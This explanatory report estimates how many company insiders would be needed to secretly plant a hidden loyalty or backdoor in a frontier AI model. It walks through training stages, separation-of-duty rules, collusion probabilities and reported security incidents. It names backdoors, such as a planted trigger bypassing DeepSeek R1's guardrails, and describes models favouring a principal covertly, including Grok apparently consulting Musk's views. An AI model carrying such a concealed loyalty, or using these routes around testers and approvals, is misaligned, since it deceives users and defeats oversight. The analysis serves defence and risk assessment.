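# How many insiders it would take to covertly change a frontier AI model's loyalties

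## What it means to change a model's loyalties in secret

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, and on the instructions and software around it when it runs. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes US government agencies adopting these systems for intelligence analysis, policy research, software development and military operations. Anyone who could secretly change a model's behaviour would gain influence over all these kinds of work at once.

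A secret loyalty is a tendency, intentionally caused and undisclosed, of a model to advance the interests of a particular person or organization, known as the principal. The people best placed to create one are insiders, the security term for people who already work at the company and have legitimate access to the data, the weights or the serving software. The number of insiders needed for a covert change depends on who handles each part of the process, so it helps to start with how a company makes a model.

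### From raw text to the user

Frontier companies publish only fragments of their production process. The Allen Institute for AI released one of the fullest public records of a whole run with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), including the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions of a family of models. The largest has 32 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards, but as far as outsiders can tell, frontier companies do the work in much the same order.

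Data engineers begin by collecting text, which for Olmo 3 included web pages and scientific papers. They remove duplicates, filter for quality and decide how much of each kind of text to include. For Olmo 3, these steps turned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into a training mix of about 6 trillion. Pre-training researchers then set up the run in which the model learns to predict the next token. A program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Infrastructure engineers keep the machines running. The main phase for the larger Olmo 3 model took about nine and a half days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes.

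Shorter stages on selected material follow. Ettinger and colleagues ran two parallel sessions of 100 billion tokens each to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then merged the results, tested the candidates and decided which to keep. They then trained the model for about one more day to handle long documents. Throughout, the training program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that staff can restart after a crash or go back and compare. The final model is the last in a series of saved files, and somebody chose which of them later stages built on.

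At this point the model can continue a text but has no settled manner or rules of conduct, which post-training supplies. Researchers train the model first on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that human labellers compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning program adjusts the weights towards outputs that the second model scores highly. A more direct method trains on preferred and rejected answers without the second model. Post-training shapes the model's values, but it is brief. For Olmo 3, it took about nine of the 56 days from start to finish, and the team ran each step several times with different settings. The stage involves post-training researchers, the labellers and whoever writes the labellers' guidelines.

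Evaluation staff test the model while it is still being trained. In the system card (a published report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes tests on snapshots from several points in training as well as on the final release candidate. Some snapshots were helpful-only models, internal versions that rarely refuse instructions. Companies keep such versions to measure abilities that the finished model won't demonstrate. The later card for Claude Opus 5 describes tests of the ability to run influence campaigns, in which the fully trained model refused the tasks and only the helpful-only version could show how capable the underlying system was.

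Senior people then decide whether to release the model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists responsible scaling officers (who oversee a company's safety policy), chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees among those who still make such decisions. Staff may already be using the model internally by then. The same paper reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) doing research and engineering at any one time. A model in internal use therefore helps to build its successor.

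For public use, deployment engineers load the weights into a deployment system, the software that passes users' messages to the model and returns its answers. Product staff write the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message, and safety staff add filters. These layers can turn one set of weights into two products. For example, Anthropic used the same weights for Claude Mythos 5, which it offered to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which it offered to everyone else with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

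Few people work on every stage. The Olmo 3 paper lists 67 authors and marks 30 as core contributors, and a frontier company spreads the work over many more people. But someone can make a covert change at a single stage, as long as later steps don't undo it.

### The definition and its two dimensions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in its summary of the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the tendency on purpose. "Loyalty" here describes a pattern of behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything.

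Secret loyalty can take several forms. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals in AI systems, describes a model that works out what the principal wants and promotes it at other people's expense. In a less ambitious form, the model performs better, or drops its usual restrictions, when a request seems to come from the principal. In a third, the model trusts what the principal says more than it should.

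Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty shows, and action breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act on it. Suppose a recipe assistant is secretly loyal to a flour mill. With narrow activation, the loyalty shows only when a user asks for rye bread, while with broad activation the model checks every conversation for a chance to help the mill. With narrow action, the model adds one fixed sentence that names the mill's flour. With broad action, it does whatever seems likely to sell flour, such as suggesting a pie instead of a salad or a double batch for the freezer. The dimensions vary independently, so a model could check every conversation and still have only the one sentence to add.

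A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, so the rye-bread version is both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne instead reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without any trigger. They attribute the difference from a basic backdoor mainly to how capable the model is, since the same tampering might produce either. Some backdoors serve no principal. In 2025 a security researcher planted text in public code that let anyone who knew about it get past the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

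Kwon and colleagues write that people can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into models with public weights, but working examples sit towards the narrow end of the scale from narrow to broad loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for anyone. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a blog essay, sets out three conditions for a broad loyalty to be a real threat: the model must adopt the principal's goal as intended, be able to hide it, and have enough ability and access to do serious harm. The essay judges that models already meet the first condition or nearly do, treats concealment as the least certain, and predicts that the third will be met once AI systems can train their successors. Training can also spill over, so an attempt to install sympathy for one ruler might produce a model that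 favours authoritarian governments generally, which people would notice. The essay found little evidence of such spillover in the experiments so far, though they tested far simpler loyalties than the ones it is concerned with.

### Bias, accident, sabotage and theft

If a model's published rules require it to favour its maker, its loyalty is open, not secret. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such cases. Banerjee and Aarne point out that consistent political slant is fairly easy to find, because evaluators can repeatedly ask the model sensitive questions. Agreeing on what counts as neutral is much harder.

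Planting an ideology in a model, even secretly, is also different from making it loyal to someone. Suppose somebody trains a model to promote animal welfare, and a certain politician supports the same cause. The model serves the politician's interests only while the politician holds that view, whereas a model loyal to the politician would change its position when the politician did.

Misalignment means that a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. It can arise in training without anyone plotting it, and it can resemble loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests this may have happened when Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering. The essay contrasts an employee who tampers with post-training data to make a model loyal to himself with a badly designed reward that accidentally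 makes a model loyal to the chief executive. The employee needs access to the training pipeline, may leave traces in logs and data, and risks losing his job and going to prison. None of this applies to the badly designed reward, which also needs no conspirators, so the question of how many people it takes arises only for deliberate loyalties. If accidental loyalties were common, though, a planted one would be easier to pass off as an accident.

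Deliberate degradation, which Banerjee and Aarne call model sabotage, makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Performance tests tend to catch it because they measure what it damages, but a secretly loyal model may score as well on those tests as an honest one.

Security researchers have given more attention to the theft of model weights than to secret changes in a model's loyalties. Information security distinguishes confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, from integrity, which means keeping it authentic and uncorrupted. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the company's own model unchanged. A secret loyalty breaches integrity, and an insider can create one without moving any data out of the company. Limits on how much data can leave a network are therefore a sensible defence against copying,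 but they do little to stop an engineer from altering the weights in place. Banerjee and Aarne note that the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft, but that there is no equivalent for protecting their integrity.

One definition of integrity is freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change is a breach even if someone with the authority to approve it did so. This definition also covers the systems that serve the model, whereas *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists only weights, training data and training infrastructure. The shorter list would leave out a hostile instruction in a system prompt.

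### Why obedience does not remove the problem

An obedient model with no agenda of its own can still have its loyalties changed in secret. Researchers call a model corrigible if it doesn't resist correction, modification or shutdown. Corrigibility helps with accidental misalignment, because overseers can fix what they find, but it helps much less when it is unclear who the overseers are.

An obedient model needs some way to tell whose instructions to follow. It gets this information from its training, its system prompt or the login details that the deployment system supplies. Someone who secretly changes that information can make the model serve them, even though it still works as designed. For example, an office assistant that books rooms for whoever the staff directory lists as office manager will book them for someone who edits the directory to list themselves.

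Better training methods have a similar double effect. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker also has to solve a version of the alignment problem, since a planted loyalty is useless if the model ends up with another goal. The difficulty of giving models chosen goals therefore protects everyone a little from this threat, but that protection shrinks as training methods improve. The essay argues that the protection is probably slight even now, because many attackers would probably accept a 90 per cent risk of an AI takeover for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence. That seems more plausible for someone already close to great power than for an engineer with an ordinary career to lose.

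Obedience does give defenders one advantage, because a model that accepts correction may lose a loyalty installed part-way through training as legitimate training continues. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* concludes that for a loyalty to last, the model would also have to resist everyone else's corrections, which gives an attacker more to achieve. Companies also keep training their models after release, so the loyalty would have to survive those further rounds. The essay leaves open whether defenders could likewise train a model to resist having loyalties inserted.

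### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person whose job gives legitimate access to the systems in question, executives included. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) quote the US government's definition of insider threat, under which an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who approves a colleague's change without understanding what it does is an unwitting insider, and gives a plot another set of permissions without becoming a conspirator. They also argue for treating AI models as insiders. An AI agent can do a conspirator's work, but a count of people doesn't include it.

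An engineer who knowingly acts alone has no accomplice who could betray the plan, but has only their own permissions. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to data, pipelines and weights, and that their actions attract less notice in the organisation than an executive's. The motive might be a grievance, ideology or personal gain. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that personal gain is probably the most common motive, because few people both hold an extreme ideology and can subvert the pipeline, while most staff are self-interested. In a case outside AI, the network engineer Terry Childs denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network.

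A recruited agent may look the same to colleagues but works for an outside organisation, typically a foreign intelligence service. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, was the senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The service can provide money and expertise, so an agent who lacks the skill to make a technically difficult change may not need a second employee who has it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the frontier companies by the time AI systems can do AI research unaided.

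A colluding team pools its members' permissions. If one person writes a change, another approves it and another runs the tests, the team can get past checks that would stop any of them alone. But each new member is another person who might refuse, resign or reveal the plan.

The executive may need very few accomplices, because staff expect to follow instructions from above and some executives can override the controls that bind everyone else. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and state actors as its greatest concerns. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the likeliest attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but concede that the categories overlap when a state recruits company staff. The types of insider also overlap. A foreign service could recruit an executive, who could then have an engineer make the change without telling the engineer its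 purpose.

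## How to estimate the smallest group that could do it

Discussions of how many people a covert change would take often confuse three numbers: how many people have access, how many people's permissions the change needs, and how many people would notice it. An engineer who alters a model on an executive's orders, without knowing why, has taken part in the plot but couldn't expose it, so whether to count that engineer depends on what the count is for.

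### Access, permissions and witnesses

A bank branch might have thirty staff who can all walk up to the vault, two of whom hold keys that must be turned together, and one guard who sits where he can see the door. The number of people a theft would involve could be thirty, two or one, depending on whether we count those who can reach the vault, those needed to open it, or those placed to see it happen.

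At an AI company, the people with access are all those whose jobs let them reach the training data, the weights or the deployment system. The more of them there are, the more people might try to change the model's loyalties, because an attempt doesn't require all of them to agree.

The smallest group is the fewest people whose combined permissions let them make a change and pass every required check. Its size depends on the company's rules and software, so an auditor could work it out without knowing anything about the staff's character.

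Witnesses are people whose help the plotters don't need but who would notice that something was wrong, such as a colleague who sees an unexplained training run. The plotters have to deceive them or count on their silence. Some witnesses may not have joined the company yet. Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, made this point in August 2025 on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. If a copy of the weights survives, he said, somebody might invent a new test five years later and discover the loyalty.

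### A company of twelve

A hypothetical company has twelve employees. Five work in sales and accounts and only chat with the model. The other seven can access the systems behind it: three researchers, two testers, a release engineer, and an administrator who manages the computers and everyone's permissions.

To change the model, a researcher writes a change to the training data, a different researcher approves it, a tester signs off on the retrained model, and the release engineer installs it. Seven people have access, but a change made this way needs the permissions of four of them.

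In computer security, rules like these are called separation of duty, which *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) defines as a requirement that no single individual may carry out every transaction in a particular set. A static rule fixes in advance who can do what, for example by barring anyone who can initiate payments from ever authorising them. A dynamic rule can let one person hold both roles but not use both on the same payment, so the software must check who the person is as well as what role they have. The invented company's rule for researchers is dynamic, because all three may write changes and approve any changes but their own.

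Li, Tripunitara and Bizri extended the idea to groups of any size. In their version, which *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) restates, a rule lists a set of roles and a number of people, and a company complies if no smaller group holds all those roles between them. The same idea gives a way to calculate the minimum group. Let $R$ be the roles that a change requires and $P(u)$ the roles that employee $u$ holds. The minimum group is the size of the smallest set of employees $V$ who cover the whole list:

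$$k = \min\{|V| : R \subseteq \bigcup_{u \in V} P(u)\}$$

Where a dynamic rule applies, the author and the approver must also be different people, even if each holds both roles. Anyone can work this out on paper for twelve employees, but a company with thousands of accounts needs software, and the answer is only as accurate as the list of permissions.

The invented company's true minimum is one, not four, because the administrator can replace the stored weights directly without anyone's approval. An attacker needs only one route, so the minimum for the company is the smallest number across all routes. Adding another approver for training changes would not raise it. If the company instead required the release engineer to confirm any change the administrator made to the stored weights, the minimum would rise to two, provided the administrator couldn't give himself the release engineer's permissions.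 More approvals elsewhere would not raise it further.

A plot may also need fewer people who know about it than its permissions suggest. The training route takes four people's permissions. If the second researcher only glances at changes before approving them, the testers' standard questions don't cover the subject of the loyalty, and the release engineer installs anything a tester has signed, then only the author of the change has to know about the plot. The other three take part unwittingly. If the second researcher reads every change closely enough to see what it does, two people have to know. If the third researcher also habitually looks through every finished run, though he isn't required to, the plotters must fool him or bring him in, which could raise the number to three.

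In general, the number of people who must know is the size of the minimum group, minus the members the plotters can deceive, plus the witnesses they can't deceive who would speak up unless recruited. A company can work out the size of the minimum group from its permissions. The other two numbers depend on how carefully people do their jobs, which is much harder to measure.

### The chance that the people are there

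The minimum group size doesn't measure how likely a company is to employ that many willing people. A simple calculation can illustrate that likelihood, though all its inputs are invented.

Suppose that $N$ people have access and that each is disloyal, meaning willing to change the model covertly, with probability $q$. Suppose also that one person's disloyalty has no bearing on anyone else's. The chance that everyone is loyal is $(1-q)^N$, so the chance of at least one disloyal person is

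$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-q)^N$$

The chance of exactly one is $Nq(1-q)^{N-1}$. Taking that away as well leaves the chance of two or more:

$$P(\text{at least two}) = 1-(1-q)^N-Nq(1-q)^{N-1}$$

| People with access ($N$) | Chance that each is disloyal ($q$) | At least one disloyal | At least two disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 39% | 8.9% |

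If each person's chance of being disloyal, $q$, is one in a thousand, cutting access from 500 people to 50 makes it about eight times less likely that the group includes at least one disloyal insider, and about 76 times less likely that it includes at least two. The chance of two falls further because, when $N$ people have access and $Nq$ is small, the chance of one is roughly $Nq$ and the chance of two is roughly $(Nq)^2/2$. On these numbers, restricting access reduces the risk more when two people are required to make a change.

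The last row is a reason for caution about these results, which depend almost entirely on the product of $N$ and $q$. If one person in a hundred is disloyal rather than one in a thousand, the result for the company with 50 people is about the same as it was for the company with 500 at the lower rate. A company can determine $N$, but it can only guess at $q$, and the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

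$N$ also grows with time. If 50 people have access and a fifth of them leave and are replaced each year, about 100 people will have had access after five years. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of them was disloyal is 9.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the original 50. Using $N = 100$ would overstate the chance of a disloyal pair, because both people must have access at the same time.

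How a company divides roles affects the risk even when the minimum group stays at two. If any of 50 engineers can approve any other's change, 1,225 pairs could collude. If 45 may only write changes and the other five may only approve them, the number of pairs falls to 225. A plot then needs a disloyal writer and a disloyal approver, and with $q$ at 0.001 the chance of having both is about 0.02 per cent, roughly a fifth of the chance of having any two disloyal people among the 50. Fixing people's roles (a static rule) can therefore be safer than letting them switch between writing and approving (a dynamic rule), even if both rules require the same number of people, but it leaves the company relying on five approvers who may be busy or on holiday.

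### Why disloyalty comes in clusters

These figures assume that employees become disloyal independently of one another. That is probably the weakest assumption in the calculation, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee has the means and a reason to try to recruit another.

As a second invented example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a foreign service targets the 50-person company. If it does, it wins over each employee with probability 0.1, and if it doesn't, all 50 are loyal. Any given employee is still disloyal with probability 0.001, as before. The chance of at least one disloyal employee falls from 4.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent, because the disloyalty is concentrated in the few cases where the service targets the company. But the chance of at least two rises from 0.12 per cent to 0.97 per cent, about eight times higher, so a company in this example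 that finds one disloyal employee probably has another.

Friendship has a similar effect. People recommend their friends for jobs, and friends often share politics and grievances. If a company breaks a promise to one team, the whole team may become resentful at the same time. But close colleagues can also more easily notice when someone starts behaving oddly, so friendship doesn't always help a plot. Hierarchy helps more clearly. When a subordinate approves a change at a manager's request, the approval is hardly an independent judgement, so two signatures may reflect one person's decision.

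Two disloyal people have to find each other before they can act as a group, and neither can easily recognise the other because both are trying to look like everybody else. If exactly two of the 50 are disloyal and one approaches a colleague at random, the chance of picking the right person is 1 in 49. Even if they find each other, they may want different things. Someone who works for a foreign government has no reason to help a colleague who wants the model to be loyal to him personally. Their permissions may also overlap, when the plot needs each to have access the other lacks.

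The chance of having at least two disloyal people overstates the danger if the two are strangers, because they would still have to find each other. A shared recruiter removes most of this difficulty, since he can introduce them or give them separate instructions so that neither learns about the other.

### Recruiting colleagues

A plot can also start with one disloyal person who persuades others to join. The recruits may be people who would never have started a plot themselves, so $q$ doesn't capture them. Estimating this risk requires knowing how people react to being asked.

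In the simplest version, everyone approached either joins the plot or reports it, and the probability of reporting is 0.2, another invented number. A group of $k$ people needs $k-1$ successful approaches, so the probability that it forms without being reported is $0.8^{k-1}$. That is 80 per cent for a group of two, 41 per cent for five and 13 per cent for ten. Each extra person cuts the probability by a fifth, and these figures cover only the risk from recruitment, before any work on the model begins.

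For a group of two, this makes recruitment a much bigger worry than chance. With 50 people and $q$ at 0.001, the independent calculation gave a 0.12 per cent chance of two disloyal employees. If every disloyal employee tries to recruit a second, the chance of having one who succeeds without being reported is 4.9 per cent times 0.8, or about 3.9 per cent. A company that judged its two-person rule by the first figure would underestimate its risk by a factor of more than thirty. The rule's strength depends mostly on what an ordinary employee does when a colleague asks for a favour that seems wrong.

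Many people would say no and keep quiet, a response the simple version leaves out. Suppose that of those approached, 20 per cent join, 20 per cent report the plot and 60 per cent decline without telling anyone. The plotter can keep asking until somebody reports him. Only joining and reporting affect the outcome, and they are equally likely, so each recruit now halves the chance of forming the group unreported. That chance is 50 per cent for a group of two, about 6 per cent for five and 0.2 per cent for ten. A group of five that did form would leave an average of six people who had heard the proposal and turned it down, and each would have to stay silent for as long as the secret mattered. Estimating how often people do so requires looking at the record of real covert projects.

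A competent plotter would start with friends, people in debt or people with a grudge rather than ask colleagues at random, and would drop hints that he could later pass off as a joke. If careful choice cut the chance that each person approached reports the plot from 20 per cent, as in the simple version, to 5 per cent, a group of ten would form unreported 63 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. To stop the plot, a report also has to reach somebody who believes it and isn't involved.

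The law probably deters some recruits, though it's unclear how much. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, and that other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They know of no court that has tested that second law against employees who used their legitimate access to subvert a model.

### What the published figures count

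Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that advanced AI could let "a small group—or even just one person" overthrow a government. This refers to the people who seize the state with the help of AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, not to the engineers needed to alter a model. The report judged that giving a prominent AI system of its day a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because the training took so much technical work. It expected this to change once AI systems could do the work themselves.

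Another reason not to borrow numbers from coups is that a coup can succeed by being conspicuous. In the interview with AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can take over a country. The plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and everyone else goes along because everyone else seems to be going along. A covert plot to change a model's loyalties can't win bystanders' cooperation this way, because they must not find out about it.

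Later in the interview, Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discussed who would be in the group. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a company's head of alignment would be very well placed to plant a loyalty. Davidson had usually thought first of the post-training staff. He concluded that the ideal coalition would include both the people who shape the model and the people who test it. He added that the testers might not be necessary if those who shape the model could see how the tests worked, which he took as a reason to keep the two teams' work separate. He gave no headcount for this coalition. Two people could cover both functions at one company, while another company might need half a dozen. Davidson and Filan both said they didn't know much about the companies' internal structure.

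A May 2026 blog essay on how worried people should be about secretly loyal models gives a larger number. It estimates that there are 500 to 2,000 possible principals, the people a model might secretly serve, including technical insiders at frontier companies who have access to training infrastructure. Without the broader group of insiders, the list shrinks to about 25 high-priority names, mainly senior officials and company leaders. The essay uses this estimate to show that testers could check a model for loyalty to each person on the list. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people a plot would need.

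The essay gives no number for the size of the group. According to the essay, training a secret loyalty into a model would probably be too hard for an individual researcher without substantial help from AI, and an attacker would likely have an automated AI researcher do most of the work. One person without that help would therefore lack the skill, whatever their permissions. AI could supply the skill, but the attacker would still need any approvals that other people control. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents write over 90 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic, while people still make the major go/no-go decisions, so for now AI can more easily replace an accomplice who writes code than one who signs off a release.

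According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. This suggests that few insiders may currently be needed if they have strong outside support, but it isn't an estimate of how many.

All of these figures rest on judgement about how companies work and what models will be able to do, and there appears to be no published empirical estimate. A company could get a better estimate by calculating the minimum group from its own permissions, as for the company of twelve, and then testing the answer. Forethought recommends that a designated team try to insert a secret loyalty under conditions as realistic as possible, to see whether the safeguards hold. If a company ran that exercise with one employee's permissions, then with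 two employees' and then with three, it would learn how many people it took and which colleagues noticed.

The public might still not see the result. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies send most evidence about their insider defences to regulators confidentially, because a malicious employee could use the details.

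## How many employees can reach the weights and training systems

The minimum group for the company of twelve was easy to work out because the example listed what everyone could do. Outsiders have only fragments of such a list for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The fragments also cover different things. A former engineer talks about stealing weights, a company describes where it keeps its code, and a news report describes staff using an unreleased model. Adding them up, or guessing from the number of employees, would produce a number with no clear meaning.

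### Six kinds of access

The most common kind of access is running a model, which means sending it text and receiving its answers. Customers can do this with released models, and staff can often do it with unreleased ones. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's employees were making heavy use of one such model, called Model 2. Neither group needs access to the weights to run a model, because a server holds them and sends back only the model's output.

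Reading the weights means opening the file, for example to study how the model works internally. On an ordinary computer, anyone who can read a file can also copy it, perhaps to somewhere the company doesn't control. A company can, however, build systems that let employees read the weights without being able to copy them.

Someone can change the weights that a training run will produce by editing its data or code, without opening a weights file. A large training run takes a lot of hardware, so a researcher who can edit the training code may still have to ask somebody for the machines. Replacing the deployed model means changing which file the deployment system loads, which a release engineer might be able to do without being able to train a model.

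These permissions are separate, so the number of people who hold one is a poor guide to how many hold another. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets a program call a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They had access to that model for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights or breached the core networks. Permission to run a model can still be sensitive. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could use an internal model to defeat the company's own security and extract the weights.

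Meta is the extreme case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), the weights of Meta's frontier model were public in November 2025, so anyone with enough storage could read and copy them. But altering a downloaded copy changes only that copy, so the number of downloads doesn't show how many people could replace the model on Meta's own servers.

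Official permissions can also understate how many employees could reach the weights. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI engineer, told the US Senate that for long periods weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This is one person's estimate of how many colleagues could have stolen models, rather than altered them, at some time before he left, though people sometimes treat it as a count of those with access.

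### OpenAI's internal security in 2026

Journalists have reported more about access inside OpenAI than inside its rivals. In early November 2026, NDTV carried a Reuters investigation in which five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), so anyone given access for one purpose could also see the rest. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material.

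OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo excludes some of its code and the critical details of its models, including the weights.

The two accounts are compatible. If both are right, many employees could read code for projects other than their own, while an unknown and perhaps much smaller number could reach the weights. Changing code, unlike reading it, may also require a colleague's approval. Wide access to the code could still reduce the number of people a plot needs if the code revealed how the tests worked, as Davidson worried, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's monorepo contained that information. But wide access also means that more people might notice a strange change.

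An outside break-in supports part of what the employees said. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Nothing in the reports suggests they reached the weights.

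Other complaints concerned management's priorities. At the end of September the New York Times reported, in an article that DT Next republished, that two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring and security around new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took such concerns seriously and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported, but recognised "a need to move faster". (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses.)

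OpenAI has since put more people on the problem. One of Reuters' sources said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint involving more than 250 people from its security, applied and research teams. It's unclear how much the two efforts overlap. On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, this time with the start-up Cathedral Systems. In late October, Cathedral had said it hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact details and basic account records.

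None of this shows how many OpenAI employees can now change a model. Reassigning many employees to repair security systems could even raise the number temporarily, because that work often requires broad permissions.

### The recording device

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, prosecutors allege that cameras filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, that he was not authorised to enter the room, and that security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

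No court has tested these allegations. Alfozan faces one count of using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent (The National, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). Prosecutors later told the court that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that more charges might follow. But the complaint doesn't allege spying (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). On 19 October, the judge ordered him held without bail. He was released in late November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released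 on bond*, 2026).

The case is about eavesdropping, not altering a model. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* The allegation most relevant to access, made in a court filing, is that he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, someone with an ordinary staff account and a good search tool could learn a lot about the company's leaders.

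### What is known about each company

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has an appendix on the security of its weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For that review, METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic has checked the company's account of weight security.

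In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google software engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. This is the best-known insider case at Google, but it doesn't help estimate how many employees can reach the weights and training systems, because the theft is not evidence that he or anyone else could alter Gemini.

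A count limited to employees can also be too low. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying in October 2023 that it didn't distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except its partner Microsoft. A full count for OpenAI at the time might therefore have had to include people at Microsoft. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside safety testers, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models from inside the company with access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Such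 access can make a company's claims easier to check, but whether the testers also become potential conspirators depends on whether they can change anything or only look.

| Developer | Date | Kind of access | Who or how many | Source | Independently checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oct 2023 | Holding weights of unreleased models | OpenAI and Microsoft; number of people unknown | VentureBeat, quoting OpenAI | Not known to be |
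| OpenAI | Sept 2024 | Copying weights by bypassing controls | "Hundreds" of engineers, at times before Saunders left | Saunders | Not known to be |
| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | Reading code for many projects | Anyone with code access; number unknown | NDTV, from five people | In part: outside researchers said they reached the monorepo |
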